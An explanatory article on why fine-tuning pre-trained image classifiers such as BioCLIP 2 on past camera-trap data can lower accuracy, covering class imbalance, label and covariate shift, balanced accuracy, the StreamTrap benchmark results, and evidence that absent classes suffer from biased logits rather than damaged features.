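# Why updating an image classifier on past data can make it worse: class imbalance, change over time, and remedies

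## What does it mean to adapt an image classifier, and what can change after it is deployed?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a list. Adapting a classifier means changing it for the place where it will be used, usually by training it further on labelled pictures from that place. Many recent classifiers start from a large pre-trained model, a network that has already learned from a huge general collection of images, and such a model can often label pictures from a new place without adaptation. The operator can therefore leave the model alone or train it on local data, and which is better depends on pictures that have not been taken yet.

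Wildlife cameras are a useful example because the camera stays in place while nearly everything in front of it changes. A camera trap is a camera fixed to a tree or post that takes a picture when its sensor detects movement. Ecologists use camera traps to estimate how many animals live in an area, where each species occurs and how species interact. Vyskočil and Picek (2024) point out in *Towards Zero-Shot Camera Trap Image Categorization* that people in many projects still sort the pictures by hand. The pictures are often poor. Sensors go off when no animal is there, night images are infrared, and animals appear blurred or very small in the frame. One collection that Vyskočil and Picek use has about 58,000 images from 20 locations in the south-western United States, with 15 animal categories and an "empty" label.

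*Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition* (Jeon, Tian and colleagues, 2026) introduces StreamTrap, a benchmark of 546 cameras for testing classifiers at fixed sites over time. One camera, C12 in the Snapshot Serengeti project in Tanzania, has 8,509 images of 8 kinds of animal after cleaning, spread over 20 intervals. An interval is normally 30 days, but the benchmark merges any interval with fewer than 200 images into a neighbour. C12 averages about 425 images per interval, which is not many to divide among eight species, and the split is seldom even.

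Cleaning the data changes the classifier's input. Jeon and colleagues drop pictures that contain people, vehicles or more than one species. They then run MegaDetector, a program that detects animals without identifying their species, and crop the picture around each animal, enlarging the detection box by half to keep some background. Even a tight crop includes some grass and soil, and Vyskočil and Picek warn that a classifier can fit to these background pixels, in effect learning the site along with the animal.

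Jeon and colleagues also assume that the list of candidate species is known in advance, because people who run a camera usually know the local fauna from earlier records. The list for a camera like C12 might include impala, gazelle, zebra, wildebeest and leopard. At the end of each month, somebody may label the new pictures, and the operator may train the classifier on everything labelled so far. The classifier is then used on the next month's pictures, so it always classifies pictures taken later than those it was trained on.

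### Labelling pictures without local training

A zero-shot classifier is a pre-trained image-text model that labels pictures by comparing them with class names, with no training on pictures from the site. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced the best-known design, CLIP, which was trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet, without a fixed list of classes. CLIP has an image encoder, which turns a picture into a vector (a list of numbers), and a text encoder, which turns text into a vector of the same length. Each training step takes a batch of N matching pairs and adjusts both networks so that the N true pairs get similar vectors and the N² − N wrong pairings get dissimilar ones. With N = 32,768, each batch has over a billion wrong pairings.

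To turn this into a species classifier, the operator first writes a short sentence for each species, such as "A photo of a zebra." According to Radford and colleagues, a sentence works better than the bare name because a single word can be ambiguous ("crane" is a bird and a machine) and because the texts in the training data were usually whole sentences. The text encoder turns each sentence into a vector $w_c$ for class $c$, scaled to length 1. The operator can also average the vectors of several phrasings. The program computes the class vectors once and stores them.

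When a picture $x$ arrives, the image encoder turns it into a vector $f_\theta(x)$, where $\theta$ stands for all the adjustable numbers, or parameters, inside the encoder. The program multiplies this vector with each class vector, entry by entry, and adds up the products. If both vectors have length 1, the sum is the cosine of the angle between them, as *Generative Models* (2026) notes: 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles. The species with the highest score is the answer:

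$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_c \; w_c^\top f_\theta(x)$$

Here "arg max" means "the class for which this quantity is largest". Jeon and colleagues use this rule with common names as the class names. They use it with BioCLIP 2, a model of the same family trained on biological data that can distinguish more than 800,000 species.

The class vectors produced by the text encoder are the weights of an ordinary linear classifier. The encoder computes them from the species' names, whereas ordinary training would estimate them from labelled examples of each species. An operator can therefore add a species by writing one more sentence, without any images. The classifier can give leopards a usable score from the first day, even if none has ever passed this camera, and an operator would like to keep this ability when training on local data.

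### Logits, loss and fine-tuning

The raw score of a class, before any conversion to a probability, is its logit. This text writes it as $\eta_c(x)$. For a zero-shot classifier the logit is the product $w_c^\top f_\theta(x)$, usually times a scale factor, because cosines for different species tend to lie close together. (Papers differ on whether "logit" means the product before or after scaling. The order of the classes is the same either way.) The softmax function converts logits into probabilities. It takes the exponential of each logit and divides by the sum over all classes:

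$$p_c(x) = \frac{\exp(\eta_c(x))}{\sum_k \exp(\eta_k(x))}$$

Suppose a picture has cosines of 0.30 with impala, 0.25 with zebra and 0.20 with leopard, and the scale factor is 20. The logits are then 6, 5 and 4, and the softmax gives about 67%, 24% and 9%. With a factor of 100, the maximum that Radford and colleagues set for CLIP, the same cosines would give impala more than 99%. The answer is "impala" in both cases, because multiplying all the logits by a positive number changes the classifier's confidence but not its labels. Adding the same constant to all the logits changes neither. But shifting the logit of one class relative to the others can change the answer. With the factor of 20, lowering the impala logit by a little more than 1 would change the answer to "zebra".

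Training needs a number for how wrong a prediction is. The standard choice is the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the correct class $y$:

$$L(x, y) = -\log p_y(x)$$

The loss is about 0.41 if the picture above shows an impala and about 2.41 if it shows a leopard. In general, the loss is near zero for a confident correct answer and large for a confident wrong one.

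Fine-tuning is further training of a pre-trained model on labelled images from the place where it is used, to lower its average loss on those images. The training program takes a small batch of images (32 in the runs of Jeon and colleagues), computes the loss, works out which direction to move each parameter to reduce the loss, moves the parameters a small step in those directions, and repeats this with the next batch. Some methods update all the parameters, others only a few.

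The training loss is an average over images, so a species with 900 pictures counts ninety times as much as a species with ten. The average includes only past images, so a low loss means the classifier fits the months already labelled. Whether the loss stays low next month depends on how closely that month resembles them.

### Class imbalance, label shift and covariate shift

People often run together three different troubles at this point, partly because one camera can easily have all of them at once.

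Class imbalance occurs when a few classes supply most of the images in a single training set. For example, a training set is imbalanced if the pictures labelled so far at a waterhole show 900 impala, 90 zebra and 10 leopards. This doesn't require any change over time, as the waterhole may have had the same mix of animals for ten years. Camera-trap data tend to be imbalanced because the cameras can only photograph animals that walk past. In the extreme case, a species on the operator's list has no training images. It is then called an absent class, meaning that the pre-trained model can recognise it and it may appear when the model is in use, but the fine-tuning data do not contain it. Fine-tuning on imbalanced data can push the logits towards the common species.

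The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) defines label shift as a change between two sets of data in $P(y)$, the frequency of each class, while $P(x \mid y)$, the distribution of pictures within each class, stays fixed. Here the two sets are the earlier months and the later ones. *Robust Label Shift Quantification* (2025) gives the example of a disease that becomes more common while its symptoms stay the same. At the camera, label shift happens when the wildebeest migration arrives and wildebeest go from 5% of the pictures to 60% but look the same as before.

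Label shift can hurt a classifier even when every animal looks the same as before, because some pictures are ambiguous. Suppose one in a hundred impala pictures, and one in a hundred gazelle pictures, is a brown blur at dusk that could be either animal. In March the camera takes 900 impala pictures and 100 gazelle pictures, so nine of the ten blurs are impala, and guessing "impala" is right 90% of the time. In April it takes 500 of each, and the same guess is right half the time. Since $P(y \mid x)$ is proportional to $P(x \mid y)\,P(y)$, a change in the species frequencies $P(y)$ changes the best probability for an identical picture. This matters little for clear pictures, since a sharp photograph of a giraffe shows a giraffe however rare giraffes have become. Label shift therefore does the most harm at sites with many poor pictures or many look-alike species.

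Covariate shift is a change in the pictures a classifier receives (statisticians call inputs "covariates"). In the usual definition, $P(x)$ changes while $P(y \mid x)$, the correct label for a given picture, does not. For example, when the rains come, tall green grass replaces the bare ground behind the animals and hides most of a leopard that used to stand out. The correct label is still "leopard", but the encoder receives a picture unlike those in its local training data.

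The migration example also satisfies the usual definition of covariate shift when every picture has only one possible label, because a change in the mix of species also changes the mix of pictures. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) removes this overlap by requiring that $P(x \mid y)$ change as well, meaning that the pictures of at least some classes look different from before. "Covariate shift" has that narrower sense here. The same paper also separates global shifts, which affect all the data, from local ones, which affect only some regions of it. Grass growing up in front of the lens is a global shift, while a failing infrared lamp is a local one because it spoils only the night pictures.

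An operator can also cause a covariate shift when building the training set. *A Primer on Domain Adaptation* (2020) traces the typical case to sampling, where the training set has too few of some observations because they are harder or more expensive to collect. For example, if an operator labels the sharp daytime pictures first and never labels the grey night ones, the training images will look different from those the classifier receives once deployed.

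In the field, these changes tend to occur together. For example, rain may change the background by making grass grow, and also change the class frequencies by bringing wildebeest. "Temporal shift" covers any difference between earlier and later data at one site, whether in class frequencies, backgrounds or both. A fall in accuracy from one month to the next is not enough to tell which of them caused it.

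### Ordinary and balanced accuracy

Whether a classifier has become worse also depends on how one counts. Ordinary accuracy is the share of all images with the right label. Balanced accuracy works out the share separately for each class and then averages over the classes. With $K$ classes, $n_c$ test images of class $c$ and $r_c$ of those labelled correctly, it is

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{c=1}^{K}\frac{r_c}{n_c}$$

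On a set of 90 impala images and 10 leopard images, a model that always predicts "impala" has an ordinary accuracy of 90%. It gets all of the impala and none of the leopards right, so its balanced accuracy is the average of 100% and 0%, which is 50%. A second model that gets 72 impala and 8 leopards right scores 80% on both measures. The first model is therefore better by ordinary accuracy but worse by balanced accuracy.

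Each ranking is right for a different purpose. If staff check every label by hand and the operator wants to save their time, ordinary accuracy is the right measure, because the first model leaves ten labels to correct and the second leaves twenty. This holds as long as the test images have the same mix of species as future images. If the camera is there to find leopards, the first model is useless. Jeon and colleagues report balanced accuracy, computed for each interval and then averaged, and they note that rare species are often the ones ecologists care about most.

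Balanced accuracy also has weaknesses. With ten leopard images, each one moves the score by 5 percentage points, while each impala image moves it by about half a point, so luck with a few pictures can decide a comparison. (Jeon and colleagues exclude species with fewer than ten images in an interval from their main evaluation.) Balanced accuracy can also be high for a model that predicts rare species too often. If the second model labels all 18 of its misclassified impala as leopards, only 8 of the 26 leopards it reports are real. An operator who wants to count leopards would also need to check what share of the reported leopards are real.

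Balanced accuracy is also connected to label shift, because it gives every species the same weight, much as if the test set contained equal numbers of each. StreamTrap's test sets are built to be balanced. A training set that is 90% impala therefore has different class frequencies from the test set, even at a waterhole where nothing has changed.

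## How often does an updated model do worse than the original?

Updating a model is worthwhile only if the updated model does better than the original on later pictures. Jeon and colleagues compared the two at 20 StreamTrap cameras, using the most obvious way of updating, and the updated model did worse at all 20. Some of their choices in building the benchmark affect how large the gap looks, so the details of the benchmark come before the detailed results.

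### From public archives to 546 cameras

Jeon and colleagues took 17 camera-trap collections from LILA BC, a public repository with more than fifty collections of labelled wildlife images. The 17 collections contain about 16.7 million images from 4,889 cameras, and roughly 42% of the images contain no animal. The benchmark keeps an image only if MegaDetector finds an animal in it with a confidence above 0.8, and keeps a camera only if more than 1,000 usable images remain, spread over at least six months. This leaves about 3.3 million images (a fifth) and 546 cameras (a ninth).

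These 546 cameras are not a representative sample of the world's camera traps. Snapshot Serengeti supplies 188 of them and a New Zealand collection another 139, so two places account for 60%. The cameras also recorded a lot of animals, and their operators have more local labels to train on than most operators would, which should, if anything, favour updating.

Within each 30-day interval, Jeon and colleagues divide the pictures into a training part and a test part, and they make the test part class-balanced. This has a side effect on the training part. Suppose an interval has 100 impala and 12 leopards, and the test part takes five of each. The training part is left with 95 impala and 7 leopards, so the ratio goes from about 8:1 to nearly 14:1. Taking equal numbers from every species always does this, because it uses up a larger share of the rare ones. An operator who trained on every labelled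 picture would start from slightly less lopsided data. (The species with fewer than ten pictures in an interval, which the main evaluation leaves out, get a separate test.)

When the sensor fires, a camera takes a burst of three to more than ten nearly identical frames within seconds. If a burst were split between the training and test parts, a model could get the test frames right by memorising the similar frames it was trained on. Jeon and colleagues therefore keep each burst in one part. Where a collection does not record which frames belong together, they treat consecutive pictures within three seconds of each other as one burst. Keeping bursts whole makes the test harder, and for some cameras it puts mostly daytime pictures in one part and mostly night pictures in the other.

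Each frame still counts as a separate test image, however, so ten frames of one leopard count ten times even though they hold little more information than one frame. A score is therefore based on fewer independent sightings than test images.

### Training on the past and testing on the next interval

Take a camera with $n$ intervals. Let $\theta_0$ stand for the parameters of BioCLIP 2 before any local training, $D_i$ for the training part of interval $i$, and $T_i$ for its test part. At the end of interval $j$ the operator has labels for everything up to that point and fine-tunes on all of it:

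$$\theta_j = \text{FineTune}\left(\theta_0;\; D_1 \cup D_2 \cup \dots \cup D_j\right)$$

The resulting model then labels the pictures in $T_{j+1}$, none of which existed when the training took place. The camera's score is the average balanced accuracy over these tests:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j=1}^{n-1}\text{BA}(\theta_j,\, T_{j+1})$$

Replacing $\theta_j$ with $\theta_0$ gives the same score for the zero-shot classifier. A camera with 20 intervals has 19 rounds. The model has trained on one interval in the first round and on 19 in the last, but the average weights both rounds equally. A low average could therefore come from a few very bad early rounds or from steady damage across all of them.

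Jeon and colleagues call a model trained this way an accumulated model. The naive version updates all the parameters using plain cross-entropy, with no method for correcting class imbalance or preserving what the model learned before.

One would expect the accumulated model to be a strong baseline, because training on everything collected so far is the upper bound that methods in continual learning try to approach. Research in that field, where models train on data that arrive bit by bit, usually assumes that old data are no longer available, for reasons such as privacy or storage. A model that trains only on the newest data tends to lose what it learned earlier, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. But ecologists archive their labelled pictures, so Jeon and colleagues let the accumulated model use all of them and put no limit on storage or computation. Missing data from earlier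 months therefore can't explain a bad score. The model can still forget what it learned in pre-training, because the training set now consists only of pictures from one camera.

### How good is the classifier before any update?

Averaged over all 546 cameras, BioCLIP 2 reaches a balanced accuracy of 84.3% with no local training, compared with 72.3% for CLIP. Pre-training on biological images adds 12 percentage points here without requiring operators to label anything.

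BioCLIP 2's scores vary widely around the average. It exceeds 90% at 161 cameras, where an operator might reasonably leave it alone, and scores between 50% and 80% at another 162. Presumably almost all of the remaining 223 fall between 80% and 90%. At 60% or 70%, the classifier makes too many mistakes for most ecological purposes, so training it on local pictures is the natural thing to try. Jeon and colleagues take this spread as evidence that many sites still need adaptation.

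### Twenty cameras, twenty losses

For the main comparison Jeon and colleagues picked 20 cameras with zero-shot accuracies from 55.8% to 97.7%. The zero-shot classifier averages 75.8% on them and the naive accumulated model 53.2%, a loss of 22.6 points. These are ten of the 20, in order of zero-shot accuracy:

| Camera | Zero-shot (%) | After naive updating (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
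| Snapshot APNR, South Africa (K082) | 97.7 | 73.6 | −24.1 |
| Serengeti, Tanzania (G13) | 86.1 | 46.7 | −39.4 |
| New Zealand (PS1_CAM7709) | 84.3 | 33.3 | −51.0 |
| Enonkishu, Kenya (C02) | 81.2 | 73.0 | −8.2 |
| Serengeti, Tanzania (M13) | 77.1 | 25.0 | −52.1 |
| Orinoquía, Colombia (N04) | 73.8 | 50.0 | −23.8 |
| Kgalagadi, southern Africa (KHOLA08) | 67.1 | 66.7 | −0.4 |
| New Zealand (EFH_HCAMH03) | 66.0 | 11.4 | −54.6 |
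| Camdeboo, South Africa (B04) | 62.2 | 61.7 | −0.5 |
| New Zealand (EFD_DCAMB02) | 55.8 | 45.7 | −10.1 |
| Average of all 20 | 75.8 | 53.2 | −22.6 |

The losses vary widely, with four of the 20 cameras losing less than 4 points and three losing more than 50. The Kgalagadi camera and the second New Zealand camera in the table start at 67.1% and 66.0%. After updating, the Kgalagadi camera scores almost the same, but the New Zealand camera falls to 11.4%, which is about what a model would score on a test set with nine species if it gave every picture the same label.

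Operators with a good zero-shot classifier have the most to lose from an update. On the ten cameras where the zero-shot classifier does best, average accuracy falls by about 31 points, from 85.9% to 55.2%. On the other ten, it falls by about 15 points, from 65.8% to 51.3%. The gap between the two groups shrinks from 20 points to 4, so the naive model's accuracy has rather little to do with how good the classifier was to begin with. This is what one would expect if the training overwrites much of what BioCLIP 2 had learned.

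Six of the 20 naive scores are exactly 25.0, 33.3, 50.0 or 66.7, while none of the zero-shot scores for the same cameras is such a simple fraction. A model that always gives the same answer would score 50%, 33.3% or 25% on a test set with two, three or four species, so these numbers could mean that the model collapsed into one answer. They could also mean that few pictures or few intervals went into the average. The scores alone don't show which, because each camera has a single number with no margin of error. The exact size of the loss at any one camera should therefore be treated with caution.

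### Does the result hold beyond these 20 cameras?

Jeon and colleagues deliberately chose the 20 cameras to cover a range of zero-shot accuracies. If the cameras had been a random sample of all 546, the updated model's doing worse on all 20 would imply, with 95% confidence, that it does worse on more than 86% of cameras. BioCLIP 2 is less accurate on the chosen cameras than on the whole benchmark (75.8% against 84.3%), which should favor the updated model because it has more room to improve. The sample also overrepresents New Zealand (10 of the 20 cameras, against a quarter of the benchmark) and underrepresents the Serengeti (three of the 20, against a third). It is hard to say whether this geographic imbalance helps or hurts the updated model.

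Results are more mixed across a larger set of cameras. Jeon and colleagues lacked the resources to run every setting on all 546 cameras, but they finished the full set of experiments on 116, including the original 20. Naive updating usually hurts there too, and sometimes much more than at any of the 20. At one Serengeti camera (L04), the score falls from 85.3% to 26.3%. But at another (B04), it rises from 85.7% to 90.0%. Scores also rise at two New Zealand cameras, from 70.8% to 75.8% and from 60.6% to 79.2%.

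The average drop in accuracy depends heavily on which cameras are included. For cameras 40 to 78 in the paper's numbering, accuracy drops from 76.3% to 54.9%, about as steeply as for the first 20. For the last 38, it drops only from 81.0% to 74.7%. The 20 cameras in the main comparison are therefore among the worse cases, and the drop at all 20 does not show that updating hurts accuracy everywhere. Naive updating lowers accuracy at most of the cameras where it has been tested, but the share for the whole benchmark is unknown.

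### How much depends on the way the model was trained?

The training settings could also account for part of the loss. The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters, peaks at $2.5 \times 10^{-5}$ for every camera and then declines. A rate of zero would leave the zero-shot classifier unchanged, so a small enough rate must limit the damage. A site with 1,600 pictures may well need gentler training than one with 20,000. Tuning the rate for each site might avoid some of the 22.6-point loss, but how much is unknown. The local pictures are still useful, since a changed training procedure raises the average at the same 20 cameras to 82.2%.

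Jeon and colleagues use early stopping to avoid training for too long. The program checks the model on separate pictures during training and stops when the results no longer improve. For a model trained on intervals 1 to $j$, these pictures come from the test part of interval $j-1$. An operator could do the same, because those labels already exist. But the training data already cover that period, and the model is tested two intervals later. If the rains arrive in between, the check cannot detect their effect. Pictures held back from interval $j$ would be more recent, though still from the past.

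All the accumulated models start from BioCLIP 2, so we can't tell from these experiments how a weaker classifier would fare. Plain CLIP might lose less and gain more from the same updates, because the cameras with the best zero-shot results lose the most. But this is a guess, since that pattern comes from comparing sites, not different starting models at the same site.

The choice of measure matters at least as much as any of these settings. If updating makes a model better at the common species and much worse at the rare ones, ordinary accuracy could rise while balanced accuracy falls sharply. We can't rule this out from the scores Jeon and colleagues report, because their test parts no longer have the natural mix of species. An operator who mainly wants fewer labels to correct by hand might therefore see a smaller drop in accuracy than reported, or even a gain.

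### Different versions of the numbers

The project page of Jeon and colleagues lists different averages for 20 representative cameras, 81.9% for the zero-shot classifier and 67.9% after naive updating. These come from the paper's first version, while the figures above come from its latest. The average falls in both versions, by 14.0 points in the first and 22.6 in the latest.

A second discrepancy could mislead an operator more seriously. According to the project page, the naive accumulated model beats the zero-shot classifier at 332 of the 546 cameras, and an improved version does so at 474. In the paper, both counts are for oracle models, which train on labelled pictures from all intervals at a site, including later ones that no operator could have in time. If 332 were the count for accumulated models, naive updating would help at 61% of cameras, which is hard to reconcile with twenty losses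 out of twenty. The paper's version is more believable because it describes how the oracle models were trained and separately counts 214 cameras where the naive oracle model loses, and 332 and 214 add up to 546.

An earlier workshop version from 2025, *Continually Adapt or Not (CAN)?*, uses the same 546 cameras and 17 collections. It concludes that operators generally need to keep adapting their models to change over time, but may need to do so less often as time goes on. This is compatible with the later result, because a model can need adaptation and still get worse when adapted in the usual way. However, an operator who had read only the workshop version might have started fine-tuning every month without checking the result against the zero-shot classifier.

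No other team seems to have published a replication since the full paper came out in March 2026, so the evidence from fixed cameras over time still comes from one team.

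## Why does training on imbalanced data damage a good classifier?

The accumulated model trains on past intervals and labels pictures from the next one, so change over time could explain its failure. To test this, Jeon and colleagues trained an oracle model on labelled pictures from every interval at a camera, then had it label held-out pictures from the same intervals. Its training data therefore include some of the changes that rains or migration brought to the site. The naive version of the oracle model, which updates all parameters with plain cross-entropy, still does worse than the zero-shot classifier at 214 of the 546 cameras (39%).

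Change over time is therefore not the whole cause. The count doesn't measure the size of the losses, since a camera that loses half a point counts as much as one that loses thirty. The oracle test is also imperfect. Jeon and colleagues trace the largest losses remaining after improved training, at six cameras, to a mismatch between training and test pictures, such as the split between day and night that can come from keeping bursts whole. This mismatch seems unlikely to explain most of the 214.

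They suspect that class imbalance is the main cause. On average, the two most common species at a camera supply about 71% of its images. These two have about 4,500 images combined, while the two rarest have about 49, a ratio of roughly 92 to 1. The oracle model should have at least a few training images of every species in the main test, so we first need to explain how training can make a model worse at recognizing a species that is rare in the data but not absent from it.

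### How class frequencies get into the logits

Suppose a network fits the distribution of its training data as well as any model could. Write $\pi_c$ for the share of training images that belong to class $c$. By Bayes' rule, the network then gives class $c$ the probability

$$p_c(x) = \frac{P(x \mid c)\,\pi_c}{\sum_k P(x \mid k)\,\pi_k}$$

The softmax function produces exactly these probabilities if the logits are

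$$\eta_c(x) = \log P(x \mid c) + \log \pi_c + \text{a constant shared by all classes}$$

The term $\log P(x \mid c)$ depends on the picture, while $\log \pi_c$ depends only on how many images of each class the operator labeled. If every class had the same number of training images, $\log \pi_c$ would be the same for all classes and would not affect the comparison between them.

Suppose a blurred picture fits a leopard four times as well as an impala. If the two animals are equally common, the model should give leopard a probability of 4/(4 + 1), or 80%. If the training set has nine impala for every leopard, the odds for leopard fall from 4:1 to 4:9 and the probability falls to 4/13, or about 31%, so the model classifies the picture as an impala. The picture adds ln 4 ≈ 1.4 to the logit for leopard, and the training frequencies subtract ln 9 ≈ 2.2.

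The model can still classify a clear picture correctly despite this bias. If the picture fits a leopard a thousand times as well as an impala, the model still gives leopard a probability of more than 99%. But a larger imbalance requires stronger evidence. For two species with a ratio of 92 to 1, the bias is about 4.5 logits, so a picture has to favour the rare species by more than 92 to 1 before the model picks it.

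This behaviour is correct by the standard of the training loss. For images such as the blurs at dusk, "impala" is the best guess as long as the mix of species stays the same. The damage appears when the mix changes or when the operator measures balanced accuracy. Some of StreamTrap's drop in accuracy must come from this difference between what training optimises and what the test measures. The zero-shot classifier avoids this problem because it was not trained on the local species frequencies, although its pre-training may have given it other biases.

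The derivation assumes that the model matches the distribution of the training data, but a large network can memorise ten leopard pictures and give the correct label a probability near 100% for each. The formula then no longer describes what the network predicts for a new leopard picture.

### A species with no training images

For an absent class, $\pi_c$ is zero and its logarithm is minus infinity, so a perfect fit to the training data would give the species zero probability in every picture. In practice, training stops long before that point. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss shows how far, and in which direction, training moves the classifier.

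For a picture $x$ with correct label $y$, the loss is $-\eta_y(x) + \log \sum_k \exp(\eta_k(x))$. Its derivative with respect to the logit of class $c$ is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \eta_c} = p_c(x) - \mathbf{1}[c = y]$$

where the last term is 1 if $c$ is the correct class and 0 otherwise. Training moves each logit against its derivative. The correct class has a negative derivative, so its logit goes up, and every other class has a positive one, so its logit goes down. In the earlier example, a picture got probabilities of 67% for impala, 24% for zebra and 9% for leopard. If it shows an impala, the derivatives are −0.33, +0.24 and +0.09.

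A class that is absent from the training data is never the correct label, so the derivative of the loss with respect to its logit is $p_c(x)$. This is always positive, so every training image pushes the logit down. The push is strongest on images to which the model assigns the absent class the highest probability, and it fades as that probability approaches zero.

Rare classes face a milder version of the same thing. Imagine adding one number $b_c$ to the logit of class $c$ on every picture. The derivative of the average training loss with respect to $b_c$ is

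$$\frac{\partial \bar{L}}{\partial b_c} = \bar{p}_c - \pi_c$$

where $\bar{p}_c$ is the average probability that the model gives to class $c$ over the training set. If leopards make up 1% of the training images and the model gives them 5% on average, training lowers the leopard logit until the two numbers agree. For an absent class the target is zero. The gradient thus leads to the same place as Bayes' rule.

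Training changes the model's parameters, not its logits directly, and it uses only the training images. The logits for a leopard picture from next month still change because the picture goes through the same encoder and class vectors. How much they change depends on how similar the picture's features (the numbers the encoder computes for it) are to those of the training images. We need experiments to measure how large the effect is in practice.

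### What happens to absent classes in practice

Tu, Chen and colleagues (2023) named the problem and introduced its first set of benchmarks in *Holistic Transfer*. They started with a classifier that could recognize all the classes, fine-tuned it on data from a new setting that included only some of those classes, and tested it on all the classes in that setting. Camera traps were one of their motivating cases.

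One benchmark uses iWildCam, a collection of camera-trap images from around the world. Tu and colleagues trained a network on 53 locations and 181 classes, then fine-tuned it separately at 21 new locations, using the earlier pictures for training and the later ones for testing. Accuracy fell from 26.4% to 1.9% on species absent from a location's training pictures, and rose from 35.7% to 51.1% on species that appeared in them. Overall accuracy barely changed, from 35.7% to 35.4%, so an operator who checked only that figure would have missed the damage.

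Part of the gain on the trained species arises because the fine-tuned model has stopped predicting the absent species and so has fewer answers to choose from. Tu and colleagues tested this by removing the absent species from both models' possible answers. The original model then scored 58.4% on the trained species and the fine-tuned model 52.7%, so with the same choices, fine-tuning made the classifier worse even at the species it had trained on.

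Classes missing from the training data are especially at risk when they resemble classes that are present. Tu and colleagues picked six pairs of fungi, each with one toxic and one non-toxic species, and fine-tuned CLIP on only the non-toxic ones. Its accuracy on the non-toxic species rose from 23.3% to 63.3%, but the share of toxic fungi it mistook for harmless ones rose from 46.7% to 96.7%. The test was small and designed to be extreme, but its result fits the way the gradient works. The model gives a look-alike class a high probability on the training pictures, so training pushes that class's logit down hardest.

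Tu and colleagues treated the loss as catastrophic forgetting. They also found that the fine-tuned model's features tended to collapse into fewer dimensions, and they interpreted this as the network having learned a shortcut that works only for the trained classes. If this explanation were complete, the knowledge of the absent classes would be gone, and an operator would have to prevent the forgetting during training.

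### Are the features damaged, or only the logits?

A team that overlaps heavily with theirs came to a different conclusion a year later. Mai, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning is Fine, if Calibrated*, took the same problem apart to find which piece of the classifier breaks. They used three groups of datasets:

- ImageNet-R and ImageNet-S contain drawings, paintings and sketches of objects from ImageNet, a large photo collection. The starting model was a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Half the classes, chosen at random, went into fine-tuning (100 of 200 and 500 of 1,000).
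- Office-Home contains 65 kinds of everyday object in four styles, such as clip art and photographs. A ResNet-50 trained on one style was fine-tuned on 30 random classes in another style, for six pairs of styles.
- VTAB is a collection of varied recognition tasks. Mai and colleagues used eight of them, with CLIP as the starting model and half the classes of each task in fine-tuning.

On ImageNet-R and ImageNet-S, average accuracy on the absent classes fell from about 23.8% to 3.5%, while accuracy on the trained classes rose from 23.5% to 81.3%. Accuracy on the absent classes also fell by 18 points on VTAB and 43 points on Office-Home.

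Mai and colleagues first tested the features alone. They set aside some labelled images from the new setting, absent classes included, and averaged the features of each class. They then gave every test image the label of the class whose average was closest. This nearest-class-mean test ignores the logits, so a bias in the logits can't affect it. If fine-tuning had destroyed the information that separates the absent classes, accuracy on this test would fall. (It is no use as a remedy, because it needs labelled images of the very classes that the operator doesn't have.)

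Their next step was to split the classifier's own decision in two. Let $S$ be the set of trained classes and $U$ the set of absent ones. For an absent class $c$, the softmax probability is a product:

$$p_c(x) = \underbrace{\frac{\sum_{k \in U} e^{\eta_k(x)}}{\sum_{k \in S \cup U} e^{\eta_k(x)}}}_{\text{which group}} \times \underbrace{\frac{e^{\eta_c(x)}}{\sum_{k \in U} e^{\eta_k(x)}}}_{\text{which class within the group}}$$

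Suppose an operator fine-tunes a classifier on images of impala and zebra, but none of leopard and hyena, and then gives it a photo of a leopard. The model outputs logits of 4 for impala, 2 for zebra, 3 for leopard and 1 for hyena. Between the two classes absent from the fine-tuning data, leopard gets 88% of the probability. But those two classes together get only 27% of the total, so leopard gets 24% and the model predicts impala. The model can still tell a leopard from a hyena, and fails only at deciding between the absent classes and the ones it was fine-tuned on.

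The table shows accuracy in percent before and after fine-tuning for both tests. The last row is a camera-trap benchmark that Mai and colleagues report separately. Where they give results only for individual datasets, the table shows the plain average.

| Benchmark | Absent classes, all answers allowed | Absent classes, only absent answers allowed | Absent classes, nearest class mean |
|---|---|---|---|
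| ImageNet-R and ImageNet-S | 23.8 → 3.5 | 27.1 → 46.6 | 32.5 → 50.5 |
| VTAB | 57.4 → 39.1 | 64.6 → 68.9 | 77.2 → 80.6 |
| Office-Home | 65.5 → 22.4 | 71.5 → 73.7 | 73.7 → 75.8 |
| iWildCam | 25.9 → 0.6 | 33.9 → 27.3 | 32.0 → 31.8 |

In the first three rows, recognition of the absent classes gets worse by the ordinary measure but better by the other two. Mai and colleagues conclude that the features are fine, often better than before, and that the damage comes from logits that favour the trained classes. If so, adding a constant to the absent classes' logits after training could undo much of the harm.

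The improvement varies a lot, though. The features gain 18 points on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-S, where the starting model was poor, but only two or three on Office-Home and VTAB. On Flowers102, one of the VTAB tasks, the nearest-class-mean score for absent classes even falls, from 92.1% to 88.5%. BioCLIP 2 is already accurate at most cameras, so its results will probably be closer to the smaller gains.

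### Why the absent classes stay distinguishable

A model can get better at classes it isn't training on, partly because of how the class vectors move. If leopards and hyenas are both absent from the training data, no training image shows how they differ, so nothing pushes their vectors in different directions. Mai and colleagues found that the vectors of absent classes all move in nearly the same direction, while the vectors of trained classes move apart. The logits of the correct absent class and its closest absent rival both fall during training, but the gap between them stays about the same.

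For the features, Mai and colleagues worked out a simple case in which the encoder is a single matrix and the feature of a picture $x$ is $z = Ux$ (here $U$ is the matrix, not the set of absent classes). After one training step on $N$ images with learning rate $\lambda$, the feature of any other picture becomes

$$z - \frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \left(x_i^\top x\right) \nabla_{z_i} L$$

where $\nabla_{z_i} L$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the feature of training image $i$. The factor $x_i^\top x$ is large when the two pictures are similar. A leopard's feature therefore moves in the same direction as those of the training images that most resemble it. If the training images teach the encoder to cope with infrared light or tall grass, pictures of absent species can benefit too.

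The argument assumes that a change of setting affects similar classes in similar ways. It also doesn't rule out harm, because if training moves features only to separate impala from zebra, the leopard's feature also moves, for no good reason. Mai and colleagues call this explanation preliminary.

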